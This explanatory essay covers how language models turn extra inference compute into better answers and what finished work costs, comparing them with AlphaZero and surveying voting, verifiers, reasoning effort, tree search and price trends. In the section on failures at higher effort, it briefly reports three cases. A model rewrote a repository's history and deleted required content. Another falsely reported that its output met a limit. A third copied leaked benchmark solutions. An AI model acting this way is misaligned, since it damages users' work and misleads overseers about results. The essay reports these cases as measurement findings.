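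Both results describe the top speed of models that use all their parameters on short texts. We can infer little about cost from them, because a model with four times as many parameters still needs four times as much arithmetic per token. In the simplified model, running at top speed costs only three times the minimum cost of the arithmetic. Erdil calls this unrealistic, because limited bandwidth between chips forces fast services to use smaller batches. In his full model, Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens when it generates 83 tokens a second, compared with about $0.11 for the arithmetic alone.

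Speculative decoding can increase the speed at little extra cost. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting each drafted token leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. In Erdil's calculations, this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raises the cost by 12%.

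### Three meanings of "fixed cost"

When people call a language model's cost fixed, they may mean that every token takes the same amount of computation, however hard it is. This is generally true of the arithmetic in a forward pass. A mixture-of-experts model sends different tokens to different experts, but it normally uses the same number of experts for each token. Long contexts add computation, but the amount depends on the text's length, not its difficulty.

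Speculative decoding makes the cost per token slightly less fixed, because predictable text needs fewer passes of the large model than surprising text. If the drafting model proposes five tokens at a time and the program accepts each with a probability of 90%, a pass of the large model yields 4.1 tokens on average, compared with 1.9 at 50%. The cost of a whole answer also varies, because a hard question may need a longer answer.

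"Fixed" can also mean that users have no setting that lets them pay more for a better answer. This was largely true of GPT-3 in 2020, apart from the modest gains from putting more examples in the prompt. It is generally not true of current models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, has a reasoning-effort scale from 1 to 100. But paying for more tokens doesn't guarantee a better result. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes a machine translation test in which extra reasoning tokens raised the cost and slightly lowered the quality score.

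In accounting, a fixed cost stays the same however much customers use the product. Training a model is a fixed cost, but inference is a variable cost. If every token costs the same amount, total spending rises in proportion to the number of tokens. Epoch AI points out in its reply to Ord that a company can spread training costs over more users but cannot do the same with inference costs.

Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to generate 900 billion tokens, or 1.8 billion answers of 500 tokens each. If the model produces a million answers, each answer's share of the training compute is 1,800 times its inference compute. At 18 billion answers, that share falls to a tenth of the inference compute. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* notes that a model's total inference cost often greatly exceeds its training cost.

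It also reports that the number of FLOP in a single inference is usually close to the square root of the number used in training. For GPT-3, the square root is 5.6 × 10^11, compared with 3.5 × 10^11 for one token. This pattern makes sense if developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, because training compute then grows with the square of that number, while compute per token grows in proportion to it.

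Some inference spending is fixed over short periods. A provider that rents eight chips for an hour pays $16 whether the chips serve one request or 300. Until the batch is full, another request costs the provider almost nothing extra. As demand grows further, the provider has to rent more chips.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

A forward pass in AlphaZero also takes roughly the same amount of computation however hard the position is. So this cannot explain why AlphaZero could use extra computation to play better while GPT-3 had no obvious way to use it to improve its answers.

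GPT-3 and AlphaZero run comparable numbers of passes but use the results differently. GPT-3 runs about 500 passes to write a 500-token answer, while AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move during training. AlphaZero's search uses all 800 simulations to choose one move, with earlier results guiding later simulations. GPT-3 chooses a token after every pass and never goes back to change it, so another 500 passes produce another 500 tokens.

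Gwern's example samples many answers from GPT-3 and keeps the best, which adds a selection procedure but leaves the network unchanged. AlphaZero already included a procedure for using extra passes through its network.

Current reasoning models still generate one token at a time, but their developers train them to write out intermediate work before they answer. Later passes can build on the results of earlier ones because those results are part of the text. The table uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its example.

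| System | Unit of computation | What sets the number of units | What more units buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game network without search | One forward pass on a position | The program's design: one pass per move | Nothing, because the same position gives the same output |
| Game network with search | One simulation, normally with one forward pass | The search budget, up to millions per move in AlphaZero's chess match | Usually a better move, with shrinking gains |
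| GPT-3 in 2020 | One token, about 350 billion FLOP | The length of the prompt and the answer | More text, with modest gains from examples in the prompt |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | One generated token, about 32 billion FLOP, or one prompt token, about 16 billion | The length of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer; the effort setting changes the amount of reasoning | Often a better answer: raising effort from 25 to 100 lifted the average score on eight tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, with roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens |

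## Can a language model also be given more computation to get better answers?

A language model can use extra computation on a question in two basic ways. It can produce several separate answers, from which some procedure picks one, or it can work longer on a single answer. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney call these parallel and sequential scaling in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Tree search and agents combine the two.

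### Many answers and a vote

In majority voting, a user asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common final answer. The answers differ because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Generating 64 answers costs about 64 times as much as generating one.

Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the model answers correctly 60% of the time. The majority of three votes is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 65%, and the majority of 101 votes is right about 98% of the time. But if the model answers correctly only 40% of the time, three votes lower the success rate to 35% and 101 votes lower it to about 2%.

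*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches a limit, which is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. Weighting each vote by a score from a trained scoring model can raise that limit if correct solutions tend to score higher.

Voting can help a better model more. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Voting among 64 answers instead of taking one raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, and raised the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from 74.4% to 83.3%. On a set of biology questions, o1's score barely changed with voting, going from 69.2% to 68.4%.

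### Many answers and a verifier

A verifier is anything that distinguishes good candidate answers from bad ones, such as a proof checker or a test suite. A perfect verifier will find a correct answer even if only one candidate is correct.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

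success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a programming problem 2% of the time has an 18% chance of writing at least one correct program in 10 attempts, 64% in 50, 87% in 100 and 98% in 200. If the user stops at the first program that passes the tests, the model needs 50 attempts on average (1/0.02). At one cent an attempt, a correct program costs an average of 50 cents, plus the cost of running the tests.

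The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a model's average score as p greatly overestimates success. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 20% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Its average is about 10%, so the formula predicts 88% success with 20 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because the model solves nearly all the easy problems but only about 2% of the hard ones. Reaching 82% takes 1,000 attempts. When difficulty varies this widely, each multiplication of the budget lets the model solve another group of problems, which is one reason scores often rise steadily with the logarithm of compute.

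OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and tested it on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose the submissions, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, using the contest's own scoring as the verifier instead of a selection procedure.

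### Verifiers that make mistakes

Few tasks have a perfect check. Suppose the test suite in the programming example passes every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of the programs that pass, only 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%, are correct. More attempts make it nearly certain that some program will pass, but they don't raise the chance that a passing program is correct.

The result can be worse when a program picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are correct and score 8 out of 10, 89% are wrong and score 5, and 1% are wrong but score 9. The program picks a correct answer from k samples only if they include at least one correct answer and none of the wrong answers that score 9, which has probability 0.99^k − 0.89^k.

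| Answers sampled | Chance of choosing a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 23 | 73% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

After 23 answers, each additional one is more likely to introduce a deceptive answer than to supply a missing correct one. Generating 500 answers costs the user 500 times as much as generating one and gives a far worse result.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same pattern in a statistical model simple enough to solve exactly. Error keeps falling as samples increase if the scorer is close to the truth, but if the scorer is far enough off, error grows beyond some best number of samples. They also observed a best number in experiments where small language models did school mathematics and other language models scored the answers.

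A good learned scorer can still help when choosing among a very large number of sampled answers. On the AIME, o1 scored 93% when OpenAI used a learned scorer to choose among 1,000 answers, ten points higher than when it took a vote among 64.

Scoring has its own cost. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field, recommend counting

total FLOP ≈ 2 × P(model) × T(model) + 2 × P(scorer) × T(scorer) + cost of other checks

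where P is a number of parameters and T a number of tokens. The scorer's term can change a conclusion. Wu and colleagues report that a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters needed about half as much compute as one with 34 billion to reach similar accuracy. Both relied on the same 34-billion-parameter scorer, whose work the published figures appear to leave out, since the compute per solution differs between the two models by almost the full ratio of their sizes. At half the compute, the small model generates about 2.4 times as many tokens. If the scorer has to read them all, the larger model becomes the cheaper choice by about a third.

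### Longer reasoning

A language model can use more computation sequentially by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. People had been prompting models to do this for years before o1, and OpenAI's advance was to train o1 to do it.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explains that a reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model trained on human text and is then trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives feedback. According to OpenAI, this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one fails. These habits make the text longer, but training reinforces them if they lead to right answers more often. The developer needs a way to judge answers during training, but the user benefits even on questions that nobody can check.

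Reasoning tokens cost about as much as any others. If a model writes 10,000 of them before a 500-token answer, it generates 21 times as many tokens as it would by answering directly. Reasoning also takes time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 took 70 hours on 400 visual puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

When OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. In both, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so a steady gain in accuracy required exponentially more compute. For example, if each 10-point gain took ten times the compute, a 30-point gain would take a thousand times as much. Similarly, each doubling of AlphaZero's search adds a roughly constant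 or shrinking number of Elo points.

Developers have since built reasoning-effort settings in different ways, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow a keyword for the effort level. With Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a program interrupts the model's reasoning at a set budget. The developers of the Inkling model gave it an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalized it for every token. The training in these methods does not guarantee that a higher setting will do at least as well as a lower one on every question.

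Sun and colleagues measured eight models from mid-2026, each at three to five settings. They left out the maximum setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it was too expensive to test. The table gives scores for GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, the cheapest and most expensive of three related OpenAI models. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.

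| Test and model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2026, sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
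| Terminal-Bench, sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |

Like the measurements Silver and colleagues made of AlphaZero in 2017, these test one trained model with several amounts of computation. The first step, from no reasoning to a little, usually brings the largest gain. The curve for sol on the AIME flattens partly because the test has no harder problems left, much as draws hide differences between strong chess programs. On Terminal-Bench, luna has more room to improve, and its score rises at every step.

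### Tree search over partial answers

Sampling many complete answers wastes computation if most of them go wrong early. A tree search can drop a bad beginning and use the saved computation on better ones. In a text version of AlphaZero's search, each node is a partial solution, each branch is a possible next step, and a scoring model replaces the value v.

Wu and colleagues tested such a search on 500 competition math problems. At every compute budget, it did worse than sampling complete solutions. They note that this kind of search often generates dozens of times as many tokens as simpler methods, because it follows many paths only to estimate how good the earlier steps were. Those paths may never become finished solutions that can be counted in a vote, whereas every sampled token is part of a candidate answer.

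They then designed a search called REBASE that uses less computation. It generates several first steps, has a scoring model rate each one, and divides the next round of continuations according to the ratings. Each partial solution gets a share proportional to exp(R/T), where R is its rating and T controls how strongly the search favours high ratings. For example, if T is 0.3 and there are 16 continuations to divide, partial solutions rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get 11, 4 and 1. REBASE does not explore any paths just to estimate a value.

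| Model | Method | Solutions | FLOP per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Sampling | 256 | 10.0 × 10^14 | 45.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | REBASE | 32 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 46.8% |
| 34 billion parameters | Sampling | 64 | 12.1 × 10^14 | 46.7% |
| 34 billion parameters | REBASE | 32 | 7.1 × 10^14 | 49.2% |

With the smaller model, REBASE did slightly better than sampling while using about a seventh of the compute. Its advantage came from the harder problems, and the two methods were about equal on the easiest ones. So search can be worthwhile for text, but this version lacks much of what distinguishes AlphaZero's search, including the repeated visits that let later results correct an early judgement.

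AlphaZero's method did not carry over well to text for several reasons, the first being that text has far more possible continuations. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and AlphaZero's network can give each a probability. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited. A search over text therefore has to sample a few continuations and may never consider the right one.

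Text also has no equivalent of the rules of chess, which forbid illegal moves and define checkmate. A text search can compute the state after each step exactly, since it is the old text with another sentence added, but nothing prevents a proof written in English from including a false sentence. If the step is an action, such as sending an email or changing a program, its effects may be hard to predict.

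Partial solutions are also hard to score reliably. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from millions of games whose results were known with certainty. A scorer for partial solutions needs examples of good and bad intermediate steps, which are expensive for people to label, and according to Wei and colleagues, automatic ways of producing them are still confined to narrow fields such as mathematics. When the scorer is unreliable, more search finds more bad steps that it rates highly, as in the example with 500 answers. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which additional search lowered accuracy.

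Ellis-Mohr and colleagues add some historical reasons. Early language models wrote such poor answers that developers gained more from improving the model than from sampling more answers. Checking an answer was often about as hard as writing one, and users expected an immediate reply.

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search is worth using when a task has many steps and a reliable final check, as in mathematics and programming. They report typical gains of 10 to 40% over taking the most probable token at every step. That baseline is easy to beat because it produces only one answer and uses far less compute. For open-ended writing, where nobody can verify the result, they found only marginal gains. They also advise against search on easy questions and when checking uses most of the compute budget.

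Learned reasoning now does part of the work of tree search. A reasoning model can try an approach, find a contradiction and go back, all in one continuous text. A later attempt can therefore use everything the model wrote about the failed one, unlike an attempt in a separate branch of a tree.

### Formal proofs and board games

AlphaZero's kind of search works very well in languages with exact rules, such as Lean, which is used to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A user applies one command at a time, called a tactic, and Lean either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that uses Lean and is modelled on AlphaZero.

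AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current state of a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and explores the most promising results. Because the possible tactics can't all be listed, the search samples some from the network and draws more along important paths. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them, so it scores the position by its hardest part.

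The network first learned from text, code and human-written proofs. It then practised on about 80 million formal problems, which another language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days. DeepMind tested the trained system with very different amounts of compute per problem.

| Compute per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Putnam problems (a university contest) |
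|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Compute rises by a factor of 360,000 from the first row to the last. Search alone accounts for the first 360-fold increase, which added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems, or about 1.2 points per doubling. In the last two rows, the system generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. This training changes the network's parameters, so it is not strictly inference, but its cost recurs with every new problem.

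At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. It spent two to three days on each of the three. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by combining proof search in Lean with informal reasoning. OpenAI reached the same level without formal tools. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's researchers attribute this to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more compute at the time of use. An exact checker makes search reliable, but even in contest mathematics, models can turn extra computation into solutions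 without one.

Extra computation has also clearly helped language models in board games. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on games written as text. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, the legal moves and their estimated chances of winning. An AlphaZero-style search used the model for everything, including the rules, and discarded incorrectly formatted output. The model and search together reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

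Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out a small search tree as text and then choose a move, with no separate search program. The prompt sets how many moves ahead to look and how many alternatives to consider, and play improved smoothly as the search grew. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a search within its own text. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because this one learned only from games, with reliable evaluations from game engines.

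### Agents that act, check and retry

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command to run, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next call. Results such as failed tests and error messages give the model real information about the consequences of its steps, which is some of what a chess program gets from the rules. Unlike a move tried in a search, though, an agent's action may be hard to undo.

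At higher effort settings, an agent reasons more before each action and usually takes more actions. On a set of software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the charge for input text rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

If each call adds m tokens to the record and the model reads the whole record every time, n calls read m × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. Going from 14.7 to 28.4 calls should then multiply the tokens read by 3.6, which is close to the actual 3.5-fold rise in input charges. The cost of a long task therefore grows faster than its number of steps.

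The same effect can make the lowest setting expensive. In one comparison, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning switched off and 5.4 with low effort, so switching reasoning off made it cost 4.6 times as much. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more tasks as its effort increased, rising from 3.4 to 5 out of 5, while its tokens per solved task barely changed.

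If someone can check the result, a user can start at a low effort level and pay for more effort only after a failure. Sun and colleagues calculated how well this would work on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, using four published runs per task at each effort level. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task when the agent gets one retry if its first attempt fails.

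| Model | Low effort, retry at low | Low effort, retry at extra high | Extra high, retry at extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Raising the effort setting takes luna from almost always failing to solving most of the tasks. At extra high effort, luna solved more tasks than sol did at low effort, for a quarter of the price. For sol, the last increase in effort adds 3.1 points and raises the cost by 59%.

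Sun and colleagues report that starting at low effort and retrying at the highest tested level never solved fewer tasks than using the highest level throughout, for any model or test in their main experiments. This result was guaranteed, because they combined the results of existing runs and counted a task as solved if either run had succeeded. The cost savings are more informative, with a median of 25% on the AIME and 42% on GPQA Diamond, but on Terminal-Bench the method raised costs for four of the eight models. The method also needs a reliable outside check on the first answer. When the models instead had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did no better overall than random choice.

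### When more effort fails

At higher effort, a model may solve new tasks but fail some that it solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high effort, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. At their highest tested effort level, all eight models failed at least one task they had solved at their lowest.

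Chance could account for most of this. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks once per level. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each of the 89 tasks at either level, it would solve about 14 at the lower level and fail them at the higher one (89 × 0.8 × 0.2). Chance could also easily produce a split of eight losses and five gains. On DeepSWE, with four runs per task, models still solved some tasks at a lower level and failed them all four times at a higher one, but Sun and colleagues say this happened about as often as expected by chance. The study is therefore a good reason not to assume that a higher setting will solve a particular task, but it provides little evidence that more reasoning makes models worse.

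Individual cases show how extra work can cause a failure. A model called GLM-5.2 was asked to clean up a software repository. At maximum effort, it rewrote the project's history and deleted something the task required it to keep. Its run at lower effort passed. In another task, sol at extra high effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the official check. Models at higher effort took more steps to check their own work, but on many tasks this did not change the outcome.

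Extra computation is most clearly wasted on easy tasks. When a model solved a task at every setting, the highest setting tested cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. AlphaZero likewise wastes computation when it searches for a full minute before making an obvious recapture.

Some apparent gains from more effort also came from models finding the answer instead of working it out. In SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which agents fix real software faults, the files included a project history that sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked at that solution in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. With the history removed and internet access restricted, it scored 59.1% at both levels, though with only 44 tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of several points. Other models still benefited from more effort in the corrected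 test. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, rose from 54.5% at low effort to 72.7% at maximum.

### The disagreement of 2021

Yudkowsky's statement that GPT-3 "doesn't scale" fairly described how people used it, and later results suggest that the problem was more than a lack of clever prompts. Even GPT-4o, a much stronger model, gained only four points on the AIME from generating 64 times as many answers. In his reply to Ngo, Yudkowsky expected somebody to invent architectures that could use more computation. That has held up even better, as o1 appeared three years later.

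Ngo was less accurate about the source of the change, which he expected to be the successors of AlphaZero and MuZero. The method that spread kept the ordinary language model, which writes one token at a time, but added reinforcement learning, which was also used to train AlphaZero. Ngo was right that making a neural network use more computation was difficult with the methods of the day, but that difficulty proved temporary.

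Gwern was right that a model with fixed parameters can do much more than it does in a single pass. Gwern's 2021 list of methods included best-of sampling, running candidate programs and step-by-step working, which are all now standard. Gwern also guessed that a small model run many times would often fall short of a large one. This agrees with Wu and colleagues, who found that small models do better when compute is limited but level off as it increases. The list did not include training a model to use its own intermediate text well, which made the largest difference on hard problems.

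Neither side's examples settled how far a language model's computation could usefully be increased. AlphaZero's search computation can vary by a factor of millions, and the rules of the game provide a perfect check at every scale. AlphaProof comes close to that range with the help of Lean, which checks its proofs. For most other work, a user can increase the model's effort by a factor of perhaps ten or a few tens. Going further means sampling many answers, which helps only to the extent that somebody can tell the good ones from the bad.

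## What does a finished piece of work cost, and how fast is that changing?

AI companies charge by the token, but customers want finished work. Token prices were a fair guide to the cost of that work as long as models wrote similar amounts for the same request. They can be badly misleading for reasoning models, because one model may write many times as much as another on the same task and may also succeed more or less often.

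### Cost per task and cost per success

The cost of one attempt at a task is

cost per attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

where output includes any reasoning. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, points out that the model and the software around it determine the number of tokens, while the provider sets the price, and that prices do not track capability. The researchers therefore publish token counts alongside costs, which lets readers compare models without relying on a price list.

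An attempt can also fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the user retries until one works, it takes 1/p attempts on average, so

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / p

Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this ratio to compare models. The following example is invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 40,000 | 5,000 |
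| Cost per attempt | $0.08 | $0.05 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Expected cost per success | $0.20 | $0.06 |
| The same, if checking each attempt costs $1 | $2.70 | $1.31 |

Model A's tokens cost a fifth as much as model B's, but a correct result from A costs about three times as much as one from B, because A's answers are longer and less often correct. The last row adds the cost of having a person check every attempt. Checking makes up almost the whole cost, so the success rate matters far more than the price or number of tokens.

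The same calculation changes which setting is cheaper in the DeepSWE results of Sun and colleagues. GPT-5.6-luna cost $0.03 per task at low effort and $0.43, about 14 times as much, at extra high effort. With one retry at the same effort, the cost per solved task was about $1.07 at low effort and $0.61 at extra high effort, because the model solved only 2.8% of the tasks at low effort.

The formula assumes that somebody can recognise a failure and that failing does no damage. Like the formula for repeated sampling, it also applies to only one problem at a time. In the earlier example, the model solved easy problems 20% of the time and hard ones 0.1% of the time. At one cent an attempt, a success would cost 5 cents on an easy problem and $10 on a hard one, for an average of about $5. Dividing one cent by the average success rate of 10% would give 10 cents, which is too low by a factor of 50.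 If a model never solves a problem, the cost per success is infinite, however cheap the tokens are.

Erol and colleagues also define a frontier cost-of-pass, the lowest cost per success of any available model on a problem, with a human expert as the fallback. They used it to judge techniques such as majority voting and asking a model to revise its own answer. They found that when these techniques raised accuracy only slightly, the gain rarely justified the extra cost.

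### When the cheaper model costs more

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran eight reasoning models on twelve tasks. In 32% of the 336 comparisons between two models on the same task, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Cost was also hard to predict for a single model, because the number of reasoning tokens varied by up to 9.7-fold between repeated runs of the same query.

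*The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes two limits of its study. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting, so the 32% could be higher or lower at other settings. They also analysed cost separately from quality, so the 32% describes the cost per attempt. Reversals in the cost per success could be more or less common, since a model that writes more may also succeed more often.

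Buyers can get an expensive setting without choosing it. When a request to Claude Sonnet 5 leaves the reasoning fields blank, the documented default is high effort, and the model decides how much to think. *The Price of Thinking* found that the effect of leaving these fields blank differs between models, even from the same provider. Someone who compares two models at their default settings may therefore be comparing one at high effort with one that barely reasons.

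Reasoning often accounts for much of the cost of a language model's work. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tested language models on tasks such as finding relevant documents, and reasoning tokens made up 28 to 81% of the reasoning models' cost. When the researchers switched reasoning off in six models, four found documents at least as well as before while generating 54 to 96% fewer tokens, and the other two did worse.

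Even two models with the same price per token can differ in cost per answer. According to *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, Google charges the same per token for Gemini 4 Carbon as for Gemini 4 Argon, but Carbon writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer. Carbon also scores higher, so a buyer has to decide whether the better answers are worth the extra money.

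### How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

List prices have fallen by roughly half per year on average. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-3 in 2020, at $60 per million input tokens, with GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, at $1, a 60-fold drop in about six years. Luna is also a far better model, so the price of any given level of performance must have fallen much faster.

To measure that fall, researchers need to hold performance constant. *Metrics of model ability* (2026) uses s(x), the performance-cost curve, for the score a system reaches with spending x. The inverse, s⁻¹(S), is the spending needed to reach a score S. The price of performance is falling if s⁻¹(S) gets smaller for the same S as new models come out.

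An early estimate, Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, found that the price per token of models that reached a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI later called this estimate poor evidence about reasoning models, because a price per token does not reflect how many tokens a model needs.

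#### The cheapest way to reach a score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, uses cost per question instead. For each date and score, it finds the lowest cost of reaching that score with any available model, reasoning setting and token budget, then tracks how this minimum changes over time. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the minimum fell by an average of 47% a quarter from 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall.

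How fast costs fell depended on the subject and on how long ago a model had first reached a given score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Costs fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because a company can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers. Costs can also fall suddenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 before dropping sharply in mid-2026.

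The price drop in Roodman and Bye's main example is much steeper than their average of 13-fold a year. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

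Much of that saving probably came from shorter answers. At Luna's list price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys fewer than 70 tokens, even ignoring the cost of reading the question, so the model must have done almost no reasoning before answering. At the same price, 30 cents would buy 50,000 output tokens.

#### Comparing models with equal scores

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest price on the market, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

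log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts as nearly four times as much progress as going from 50% to 55%. β₂ measures how quickly cost falls among models with equal scores. If it is −2 in natural logarithms, cost falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

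The main estimate covers only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. When every model was included, costs fell almost half as fast. Costs also fell much faster as difficulty rose, by 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The science estimate used 93 models, but the one for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, used only 19 and is much less certain.

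To find out what caused the fall, Gundlach and colleagues also looked separately at models whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of the chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes their breakdown for GPQA Diamond. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.3 a year and better algorithms for 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), which multiply to about 4.2.

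#### A price index for the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, using a method economists have long applied to computers. The simplest price index tracks each product's price over time. It misses most of the change in AI because new models usually launch at about the same price as the models they surpass. If a provider sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then offers a much better one for $10, capability has become cheaper even though no price has changed.

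A hedonic index, which estimates price changes at constant quality, can detect this. Zhu fitted

log(price) = α + β · capability + δ(month)

to 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. β is how much more a token costs when it comes from a more capable model, and the changes in δ show how prices move once the equation has accounted for capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, δ fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms. That is a fall of about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. An index that followed each model's own price recorded 7% a year.

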